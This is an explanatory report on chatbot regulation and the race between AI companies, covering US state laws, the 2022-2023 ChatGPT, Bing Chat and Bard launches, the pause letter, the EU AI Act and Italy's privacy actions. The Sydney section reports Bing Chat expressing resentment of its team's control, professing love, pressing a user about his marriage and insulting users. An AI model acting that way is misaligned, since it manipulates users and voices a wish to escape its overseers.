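# Chatbot Regulation and the Race Between AI Companies

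## What chatbots are and which rules applied to them

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote one called ELIZA, which picked out keywords in what a person typed and used them to fill in stock replies. The chatbots of the 2020s can converse about almost anything. Each runs on a large language model, a program that a company has trained on enormous quantities of text. OpenAI released the best known of these chatbots, ChatGPT, on November 30, 2022. Hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots over the next few years, while several companies competed to release stronger models first. Most governments had no rules written for such products. Some now do, including many American states, so any claim about a "lack of regulation" needs a date and a place.

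### From a general model to a chatbot

Building a chatbot takes roughly three stages. In the first, a developer (the company that trains the underlying model) sets up a neural network containing billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, the network outputs a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The training procedure compares this output with the piece that actually came next, then adjusts the numbers to make that piece more probable. After trillions of these corrections, the network can continue nearly any kind of text, such as a recipe or a legal brief. It is still poor at answering questions, because a plausible continuation of one question is often another question.

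The developer fixes that in the second stage by training the model further on examples of good conversations and on people's ratings of competing answers. The operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, carries out the third stage. It writes standing instructions that users normally don't see, adds filters, and gives the product a name and an interface. It may also connect the model to a search engine or to stored notes on past conversations.

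This last stage is cheap and largely determines what the product is. A model connected to a search index is a search tool, and one instructed to give hints instead of answers is a tutor. A model given a first name, a personality and a memory of the user's troubles is a companion chatbot, meaning one that a company designs, or a person uses, to simulate friendship, romance or another continuing relationship. Users can also turn a general assistant into a companion themselves by asking it to play the part.

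Many laws depend on how a product or service is used, which makes them awkward to apply to chatbots. Medical-device rules apply to products whose makers intend them for diagnosis or treatment, and licensing rules apply to people who practice therapy. AI policy also tends to depend on use. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, point out that policymakers developed many of their tools over the past decade in response to predictive AI, which includes programs for scoring loan applicants. A regulator can measure how often such a program errs at its one job, and for whom, but a chatbot has no single job to measure. Wang and Barocas argue that some of the assumptions behind those tools no longer hold for generative AI, which produces text or images, even as policymakers try to cover both kinds of AI with a single target.

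It is difficult to write a bill that covers only certain chatbots. An earlier version of the GUARD Act, a federal proposal to restrict minors' access to some chatbots, could have covered nearly every AI chatbot or search tool, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Lawmakers then narrowed the bill to companion chatbots, but it can still be unclear which products count as companions. Schools are taking an interest in tutoring chatbots that may adopt a persona, and Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, told the trade publication K-12 Dive that such tools fall into a "gray area" under bills of this kind. Senator Josh Hawley, the bill's sponsor, said at a hearing that it would not affect schools using chatbots for education, and Washington State included an exemption for educational chatbots in its own law.

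Exemptions can also make a bill's scope unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), a Washington think tank's survey of state bills, notes that many bills exempt customer service chatbots. A support chatbot may also answer general questions or drift into wider conversation, and many of the bills do not specify whether its primary purpose determines whether it is exempt. State legislatures are still working with several competing definitions of a chatbot.

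### Rules for the product and rules for the model

The developer and operator of a chatbot can be the same company, as with OpenAI, which trains its own models and runs ChatGPT. Often they are different companies. Microsoft's Bing Chat ran on an OpenAI model, and many smaller firms rent access to another company's model and sell the resulting product under their own name. A legislature therefore has to decide whether a rule applies to the developer, the operator or both.

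Eichen and Leong (2026), two attorneys at the law firm ZwillGen, explain in *Chatbot laws* that the state laws make the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users, responsible for compliance, whichever language model the chatbot uses. This is sensible because the operator chose the persona and the audience, and is the only party with a direct relationship to the user. But an operator that rents its model usually has limited power to retrain it. If the model tends to agree with a user's delusions late in a long conversation, the operator can add instructions and filters or change supplier, but may not be able to do much else.

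A second body of law concerns the model itself. California, New York and Illinois have laws about frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that these laws use thresholds of computing power to define which models they cover. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, regardless of whether the public ever chats with the model. These laws address what a model could help someone do, such as mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, whatever product it is used in.

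Debate about frontier models centers on pre-release testing, system cards and safety frameworks. In pre-release testing, a company checks a model for dangerous abilities or harmful behavior before offering it to the public. A system card accompanies a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is the developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when they appear. Chatbot laws instead deal mostly with the conversation, including whether the user knows that a machine is replying, what happens when someone mentions suicide, and what a fourteen-year-old can see.

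A companion app that runs on a small, cheap model can fall under a chatbot law but outside every frontier law, however intimate its conversations. A very large model that only a company's own engineers use may be covered only by a frontier law. ChatGPT is a public chatbot that runs on a frontier model, so both kinds of law are likely to apply to it.

Which rules deserve priority is disputed. Migliorini's *More than Words* (2024), a law paper on commercial chatbots, argues for shifting attention from existential threats to the immediate risks of products already on sale. Migliorini considers those risks worse because companies distribute chatbots for profit and nobody has done much to improve users' understanding of them. This is a fair criticism of the debate in 2023 and early 2024, but it fits American legislation in 2026 less well, since chatbot bills, most of them about ordinary consumer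 harms, have become one of the busiest areas of AI lawmaking.

### The laws already in force in November 2022

When ChatGPT appeared, almost no statute mentioned chatbots. The few that did were narrow, such as a California law against using undisclosed bots for sales or election campaigning, which was enacted in 2018 and took effect in July 2019. General law still applied to chatbots, and three branches of it matter most.

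Consumer protection law prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and lets the US Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and similar authorities act against a company that misdescribes its product. Data protection law, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, limits what personal information a company may collect and use, and lets regulators fine the company or order it to stop. Product liability law requires a maker or seller to pay for harm caused by a defective product. A person harmed by a chatbot can get compensation under it if a court accepts that the chatbot is a product and that a defect in it caused the injury.

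Lawyers have also used statutes that long predate chatbots. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis of 284 legal disputes involving companies that deploy AI, counts 2 chatbot cases in 2021 and 30 in 2025 under wiretap law, which restricts the interception of private communications. This was the fastest-growing category in the analysis. Older laws can apply to chatbots, but only where their wording happens to fit, and wiretap law fits the recording of a conversation far better than it fits bad advice given in one.

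These laws also apply mostly after a product is released. A new drug needs a regulator's approval before it can be sold, but no general law in 2022 required a company to show that a chatbot was safe to talk to before releasing it. The closest requirement was in the European data regulation, which required companies to assess in advance any processing of personal data likely to put people's rights at high risk.

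### Why rules tend to come late

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980, in *The Social Control of Technology*. The Futures Garden's *Collingridge Dilemma*, a primer on the idea, explains that a technology is easy to change early on, because no industry has grown up around it, no lobby groups have formed and no careers depend on it. But nobody knows yet which harms will materialize, so regulation is guesswork. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive.

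Chatbots fit the first half well. In June 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) was still defining terms for its members. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2025) has a section of key concepts and another of questions for policymakers to explore. Chatbots fit the second half less well, because an operator can change a chatbot's standing instructions overnight, which nobody can do to a motorway network. The business around the chatbot does become harder to change. Once a company has built its revenue on long conversations and users have grown attached to a particular persona, a rule that limits either will meet resistance, however simple the code change.

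*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and Regulatory Caution* (2023), a Center for Data Innovation think-tank paper published six months after ChatGPT's release, argued for waiting to regulate. It argued that fears about a new technology rise, peak and then fade as the public gets used to it, and cited the printing press, the phonograph and early cinema. The pattern is real, but those examples are all panics that came to nothing, whereas the harms of leaded gasoline and asbestos were real. By March 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum knew of 13 lawsuits over chatbots, most of them brought by parents whose children had killed themselves, or had harmed themselves or tried to, after exchanges with chatbots. These lawsuits are allegations and don't by themselves prove that chatbots caused the harm.

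Regulating early is risky too, because the rules can quickly become outdated. Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* gives the example of China's rules on synthetic media, issued in November 2022, the same month ChatGPT launched.

Competition makes the timing harder still. An AI race is competition in which developers expect large gains from being first, and so are tempted to sacrifice caution for speed. Suppose a company could spend two more months testing a model. It loses little if its rivals do the same, but if they release their models in the meantime, it may lose customers, investors and staff to them. Each company is therefore tempted to cut testing short. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party would prefer joint restraint but gains by not restraining itself. Ordinary firms also compete on speed, but AI developers expect a larger prize and believe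 that whoever gets ahead may stay ahead.

A race worsens both halves of Collingridge's dilemma, since products reach a mass public sooner and officials have less time to learn about them while change is still easy. Governments can also see themselves as competitors in the race. In December 2025 the Trump administration issued an order against state AI rules, which it justified, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by the need to compete, particularly with China. Governors, members of both parties in Congress and civil society groups objected, and many of them doubted that the order had a legal basis.

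### How many chatbot laws there are

The Future of Privacy Forum counted five states that enacted chatbot laws anyway in 2025: California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah. As of June 2026, Eichen and Leong counted 11 states with such laws: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. A bill in a twelfth state, Hawaii, was awaiting the governor's signature.

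Counts of chatbot laws vary with the definition. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, which Gluck and Fryc (2026) compile for the Future of Privacy Forum, listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states in late August. This differs from Eichen and Leong's count because Hawaii's governor had signed by then and because the tracker includes Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. Eichen and Leong probably left those three states out because they were counting laws with a common structure, in which some duties protect all users and further ones protect minors. The only duty the tracker lists for Maine's law is to disclose that the chatbot is not human.

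The number of chatbot bills has grown faster than the number of laws. The Future of Privacy Forum was following 98 chatbot bills in 34 states in March 2026. By November, its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed nearly 126 bills in 37 states for the year. Eleven of the 16 laws on the August list date from 2026, so fewer than one in ten of the year's bills had become law by August.

Congress appears to have passed no chatbot statute as of early December 2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted AI law as of August 3, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. On June 29 the House voted 267 to 117 to pass the KIDS Act, a children's online safety bill that would require parental controls for chatbots, as Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*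 (2026) reported. A rival bill was pending in the Senate. Two Senate bills specifically about chatbots cleared the Commerce Committee on August 5 and then needed votes from the full Senate, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group. In mid-November senators still hoped to pass some online safety legislation in the annual defense bill, but the measure described in Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026) concerns lawsuits against online platforms by victims of child sexual exploitation.

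## The launches of ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard, 2022 to 2023

In mid-November 2022, before any of the chatbot laws of 2025 and 2026 existed, an executive at OpenAI told staff to release a chatbot quickly. Its working name was "Chat with GPT-3.5", after the model it ran on, according to *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023). OpenAI had finished training that model early in the year. It had decided in the fall to shelve the chatbot and concentrate on products for particular fields, but those didn't catch on among its own staff, according to Forbes reporting in Willison (2025), a software developer's blog.

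OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 as a free "research preview". OpenAI (2022) said it wanted to get feedback from users and learn about the program's strengths and weaknesses. It acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers and sometimes followed harmful instructions, and it expected its content filter to miss some unsafe material.

Few people at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch, according to an account in Willison (2023). Others bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. Later estimates differ. A firm that estimates web traffic produced the widely repeated figure of 100 million users, while two people with knowledge of the numbers said there were more than 30 million after two months. Willison,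 in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considers the lower figure much more reliable.

### Google's code red

Google could have released a chatbot first. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but considered it too risky to release, according to The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 investigation that draws on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of the two companies. Google presented a later system, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not release it to the public either. After ChatGPT appeared, employees asked at a staff meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that Google had similar technology but that moving too quickly was a major "reputational risk" for a company so much larger than OpenAI, according to Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)*.

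In 2020 Google blocked two of its ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, from publishing a paper on the dangers of large language models. In January 2022 it refused to let another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, publish a paper on the security and privacy risks of the largest models. Suppressing criticism and holding back a product both protect a company's reputation, so Google's restraint before ChatGPT doesn't prove that its safety reviewers had much power.

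The restraint ended within weeks. By December Google's leaders had declared a "code red" and decided that the public might forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an "experiment", according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which draws on accounts from 18 current and former workers. The New York Times reported that Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the executives who review new technology that they should fast-track AI projects. Some of them answered that they would maintain safety standards.

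Google scores its products for readiness in several categories before releasing them, and engineers still had to reach 100 percent in some, such as child safety. But at a December meeting, Jen Gennai, who led the team responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, suggested that a product might launch with 80 or 85 percent instead of 99 on "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported in January that Google had also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms, and that employees at Meta were circulating memos urging faster approvals there.

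### Three days in February 2023

On February 6 Pichai announced Google's chatbot, Bard, which ran on a small version of LaMDA. Google's *An important next step on our AI journey* said "trusted testers" would get access immediately and the public would get it in the coming weeks.

Microsoft held its own event the next day. It added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using an OpenAI model more powerful than the one behind ChatGPT. People could join a waitlist for a limited preview, which Microsoft (2023) planned to extend to millions within weeks. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the audience that the "race starts today" in search (Goldman, 2023). Fortune (2023) wrote that both announcements had "a strange odor of hastiness" and that it was unclear which company was reacting to the other.

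On February 8 Reuters found an error in Google's advertisement for Bard. In the advertisement, a user asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. One of Bard's answers credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which the Very Large Telescope had taken in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value that day, and its shares fell by as much as 9 percent. RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong* also links the fall to a disappointing presentation in which Google gave no details of how or when it would add Bard to its search engine. A Google spokesperson said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, which the company was starting that week.

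Investors may have been just as worried that Google was behind, so the fall is not clear evidence that they were punishing carelessness. Microsoft's demonstration also contained mistakes, according to a report that OnMSFT covered on February 14, and three days later the same site reported an analyst's prediction that Microsoft's shares would rise 15 percent.

### Sydney

People in the Bing preview soon posted strange conversations. Bing Chat insisted to some users that the year was 2022 and told those who corrected it to "change their attitude", according to Fortune (2023). TweakTown reported that it called another user an "enemy" and, in a separate exchange, described itself as "perfect".

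The most famous conversation with Bing Chat took place on the evening of February 14 and lasted two hours. Roose (2023), a New York Times columnist, published the transcript in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. Roose asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people repress. It replied that if it had one, it would be tired of the Bing team's control and would want to be alive. After about an hour it said that its name was Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name, and that it loved Roose. It then insisted that Roose's marriage was unhappy. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and links, then went back to declaring love.

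Roose acknowledged deliberately pushing the chatbot and did not think it was sentient. In a long chat, the model continues from everything both sides have written, so an hour of talk about dark desires makes more of the same likely. Microsoft gave a similar explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week. It wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about what it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It also reported that 71 percent of ratings on Bing's AI-powered answers were positive.

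On February 17, three days after Roose's chat, Microsoft limited users to 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day. It also announced, under the title *The new Bing & Edge*, that the program would clear its record of the conversation after each session. These changes removed the conditions for the worst replies without retraining the model. Microsoft raised the daily limit to 100 exchanges on February 24 and, by March 8, allowed 10 per session and 120 per day, according to Digital Trends.

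Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But Microsoft had already begun testing a chat feature called Sydney outside the lab, in India in late 2020, using earlier models. On November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude and had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they closely resemble what American users saw in February.

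Microsoft seems not to have acted on the complaint. According to Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, a customer service representative on the forum asked whether it was about Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, first claimed that the trials had produced "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that the team had missed some cases. So Microsoft had received a warning eleven weeks before the launch, but the people deciding on the launch may not have known of it.

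According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in TechYes, OpenAI also warned Microsoft against rushing out a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. The two companies had a joint safety board to review powerful models before release, with procedures dating from 2021, and Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models that went through such a review. A later New Yorker investigation found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the Indian tests and later confirmed it. Microsoft's list and the New Yorker's finding can both be true if the review came after the test.

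### The reviewers' objections

Meanwhile, Google's employees were trying out Bard. Bloomberg reported that one called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that when asked how to land a plane, it regularly gave advice that would have led to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers about scuba diving could get someone killed. In February, nearly 7,000 employees viewed an internal message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it.

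In March two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking Bard's release. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation from the reviewers' document and played down the risks. Gennai disputed this. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks, and that the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed because Bard was an experiment. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders had then made the decision. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

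Calling Bard an "experiment" lowered the public's expectations and, if Gennai's account is right, also took away the reviewers' say over the launch. Google maintained that responsible AI was still a top priority and that it had limited the release because of these internal debates. Some of its employees also thought the checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

The warnings at Microsoft began earlier, around May 2022, when ethicists and other employees wrote that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. In October, Microsoft moved most members of its Ethics and Society team to other groups. The few who remained joined the Bing team's daily meetings, and after the launch they recorded further concerns, including that users might mistake the chatbot for a human. Microsoft laid them off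 in mid-March 2023. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, replied that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that experts from across the company had worked on Bing.

Most of this account comes from anonymous employees, and people are more likely to talk to journalists when they are unhappy with a decision. But the two newspapers also had internal documents, and the companies mostly disputed what the events meant. Since no law required anyone's approval before a launch, a reviewer who lost the argument inside the company had no outside authority to appeal to. Matsakis cites the ethics consultant Reid Blackman, who thought it was hopeless to expect companies to make large financial sacrifices that the law doesn't require.

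### Whether rivalry caused the haste

The sequence of events at Google points strongly to rivalry as the reason it released Bard. The company had kept Meena and LaMDA from the public for years, and neither investigation suggests that the technology suddenly became safer in December 2022. The difference was that a competitor now had a popular chatbot. Google also learned from ChatGPT's success that millions of people would happily use a chatbot that made things up, and a company with no rivals might have acted on that knowledge too. But it would have had less reason to hurry, since people would presumably still have wanted chatbots six months later.

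ChatGPT can't fully explain Microsoft's actions. Nadella decided in the summer of 2022 that OpenAI's technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it, and the ethics team began to break up in October, before ChatGPT was released. An older rivalry with Google in search fits those dates better. In March 2023 another Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, wrote in an internal email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, sometimes with a head start of only weeks. The email shows the thinking behind an AI race, but it was written a month after Bing Chat's launch, so it is better evidence of the mood at Microsoft than of the original decision.

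OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors. Willison took Roose's reporting to mean that the company released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged. A Business Insider article summarized in Briefly mentions rumors of a chatbot from Anthropic, a rival.

The companies gave another explanation, that they could find some faults only by letting the public use the product. OpenAI gave this as its purpose from the first day, and Microsoft wrote after a week of Bing Chat that the work "can't be done solely in the lab". Pichai wrote in May that the only race that really mattered was the one to build AI responsibly, PYMNTS reported.

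Companies have a good reason to let outsiders try a chatbot, because few people talk to a search engine for two hours and it is hard to guess what they would type if they did. But a company can learn from a few thousand testers and delay the release until it has fixed the problems they find. Google had outside testers for six weeks, then released Bard over its own reviewers' objections. Microsoft had feedback from India and missed it. Google also didn't need the public's help to check Bard's claim about which telescope first photographed a planet outside the solar system. The rush to release these chatbots is explained by rivalry between the companies, not by the wish to learn from users.

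### The pause letter

On March 22, the day after Google opened Bard, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. They wanted labs and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing compliance. They also wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they called on governments to impose it if the labs could not arrange it quickly. These conditions were meant to deal with the collective-action problem.

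The proposed pause was narrower than many people assumed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause did not cover all AI research, or the use of systems already on the market. ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard would therefore have stayed available even if every lab had complied.

According to The Decoder, early signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk and three researchers at DeepMind, Google's sister company. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that by April 19 Musk was raising money for a new AI company. A pause by the leading labs would have helped a newcomer, so Musk's signature was easy to dismiss, but that objection hardly applies to Bengio or Russell.

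The labs did not pause, and on May 4 Microsoft (2023) announced new features for Bing Chat and credited the preview with helping it reach more users. Governments paid more attention than the companies. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT around the end of March, and over the following months the European Union strengthened its draft AI law and the US Congress held hearings, as Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) recounted in September. By then more than 30,000 people had signed the letter. One of them, the psychologist Gary Marcus, complained that there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws. That was true of Congress, but China's rules for generative AI had taken effect in August.

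## Earlier rules in the European Union and China

China's rules took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. The European Union had started earlier, with a draft law in April 2021, but the law's chatbot provisions did not apply until August 2026. In the meantime, mainly privacy regulators policed chatbots in Europe, and Italy's acted first.

### A draft written before ChatGPT

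On April 21, 2021, the European Commission, the European Union's executive, presented its draft AI Act in *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), calling it the first legal framework for AI anywhere. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses and put most of its duties on "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants or assessing credit. Chatbots belonged to a lower level, "limited risk", where the only requirement was that users know they were dealing with a machine, so that they could decide whether to continue, according to a copy of the announcement on EUbusiness. Spam filters and video games were in the lowest level, which carried no duties.

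BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, objected the same day in *EU proposal for artificial intelligence law is weak on consumer protection* (2021) that the rules covered a very limited range of uses. This was accurate for chatbots, since a company could have met the draft's main requirement for a product like ChatGPT with one line of text at the top of the screen.

The draft also had no suitable category for the model a chatbot runs on, because it classified systems by use, and a model's developer often can't know how customers will use it.

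*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), a comparison of the EU, China and the United States, says that ChatGPT's rapid spread caught European policymakers off guard and led them to make significant adjustments to the AI Act. That is only partly right. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recounts that the Council, where national governments vote, had already included a new section on general-purpose AI in the position it adopted on December 6, 2022. ChatGPT had been released only six days earlier, too recently for twenty-seven governments to have drafted and agreed on the section in response. ChatGPT's influence is easier to see in the European Parliament's position of June 2023, which added separate duties for foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products.

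Industry groups wanted general-purpose AI left out of the Act, according to a Tech Monitor article listed in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023). TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials the year before that GPT-3 was not by itself a high-risk system. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* also mentions LAION, a German nonprofit that promotes open-source AI, and President Emmanuel Macron of France, who openly sought exemptions for open-source developers such as the French company Mistral. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct for foundation models in place of binding duties, while the European Parliament pushed for binding duties. Macron's role shows how competition between companies can influence lawmaking, because a government with a promising national company has a reason to argue that company's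 case.

The two sides reached a deal in December 2023, after three days of negotiation. The deal gave every developer of a general-purpose model some duties. Open-source developers got fewer, unless their models were among the most capable. Developers of those models got extra duties, whether or not the models were open source. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, and it entered into force on August 1.

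### What the Act requires of a chatbot

The disclosure rule in Article 50 of the Act binds a chatbot's operator, even one that rents its model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) appeared on July 20, thirteen days before the rule took effect. Under the guidelines, a single prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a statement that the system "uses LLMs", which many users would not understand. The chatbot must also identify itself as AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it. The Commission expects periodic reminders from AI companions and from chatbots that talk with children or people in distress. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

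An operator can skip the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they were dealing with AI. If the users are likely to include children or elderly people, the operator has to assume less knowledge and attention. The operator of a chatbot open to the general public therefore probably can't rely on this exception.

Disclosure deals with impersonation and fraud and may help a confused user, but it does much less about the conversations that have caused the most alarm. Roose knew that Sydney was a program, and most people who grow attached to a companion chatbot presumably know that it is one too. Another article, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses such as young age, in ways likely to cause significant harm. It could apply to a companion chatbot, but a regulator would have to prove both the manipulation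 and the likely harm.

Developers of general-purpose models have heavier duties. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), they must write technical documentation, give instructions to companies that build on the model, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The instructions matter most to operators that rent a model, because they can't examine its training themselves. Developers of free and open-source models need only comply with copyright law and publish the training summary, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act as adopted presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold for frontier models. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

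All of these model duties began on August 2, 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, require safety measures, have a model withdrawn from the market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice, and intended to keep the new powers for cases where talking fails. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had already signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

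Other parts of the Act were delayed. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the "digital omnibus", in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before those rules were due to apply. Its preamble gives two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them.

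This delay hardly affects ordinary chatbots. It does not cover the disclosure rule, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Providers of systems already on sale did get four extra months to add machine-readable marks to the text, images and sound those systems generate. The omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or sexual material involving children. The Commission had begun investigating X under a different law in January 2026, after such images appeared there and raised questions about its chatbot Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

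After these changes, the dates that matter for a chatbot are as follows.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Anyone who sells or uses the system | February 2, 2025 |
| Documentation, copyright, training summary | Developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 (fines from August 2, 2026) |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Developers of models with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 (fines from August 2, 2026) |
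| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Operators | August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on output | Companies whose systems generate content | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026, for systems already on sale |
| Ban on sexual images without consent | Anyone who sells or uses the system | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk rules, for example for a chatbot that screens job applicants | Mainly the system's maker | December 2, 2027 (August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products) |

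The omnibus also changed who supervises a chatbot. If one company or corporate group makes both the model and the chatbot, as with ChatGPT, the AI Office alone supervises it, with some exceptions. If the operator uses another company's model, a national authority is normally responsible, unless the chatbot is part of a very large online platform or search engine. A national authority would therefore usually supervise a small companion app built on another company's model. Delays in setting up national authorities helped to cause the omnibus.

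### Italy's privacy regulator steps in

None of these rules applied in early 2023. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead. A chatbot can't reply without processing what the user types, so an order to stop processing Italians' personal data is in effect an order to switch off the chatbot in Italy.

The Garante first did this to Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka. On February 2, 2023, it ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the lack of age checks and the risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. The Garante reasoned that Luka could not rely on a contract with children to justify using their data, because children can't validly make such a contract under Italian law.

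The Garante next acted against ChatGPT, on March 30. Ten days earlier, a data breach had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (2024) recounts that the Garante accused OpenAI of collecting personal data unlawfully and failing to keep minors away from unsuitable material, and that OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

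On April 11 the Garante set out its conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used personal data to train its models, and it could no longer claim that its contract with users justified this. It had to let people object to this use of their data, whether or not they had ever used ChatGPT, and let them ask for false information about them to be corrected or erased. It also had to start asking users their age immediately, submit a plan for age verification by the end of May, and run an information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI made the most urgent changes and restored the service on April 28.

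The Garante won substantial concessions through four weeks of pressure in one country, including an objection form and an age question. But the GDPR concerns personal data, so the conditions did not address problems such as bad medical advice or chatbots that encourage dependence. The Replika case involved problems more like these, but the Garante still had to argue from the legal basis for processing data.

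The fines took longer. In December 2024, the Garante announced a €15 million fine for OpenAI, having found that the company trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and told users too little. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called it the first fine for generative AI under the GDPR. The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, more than two years after its first order.

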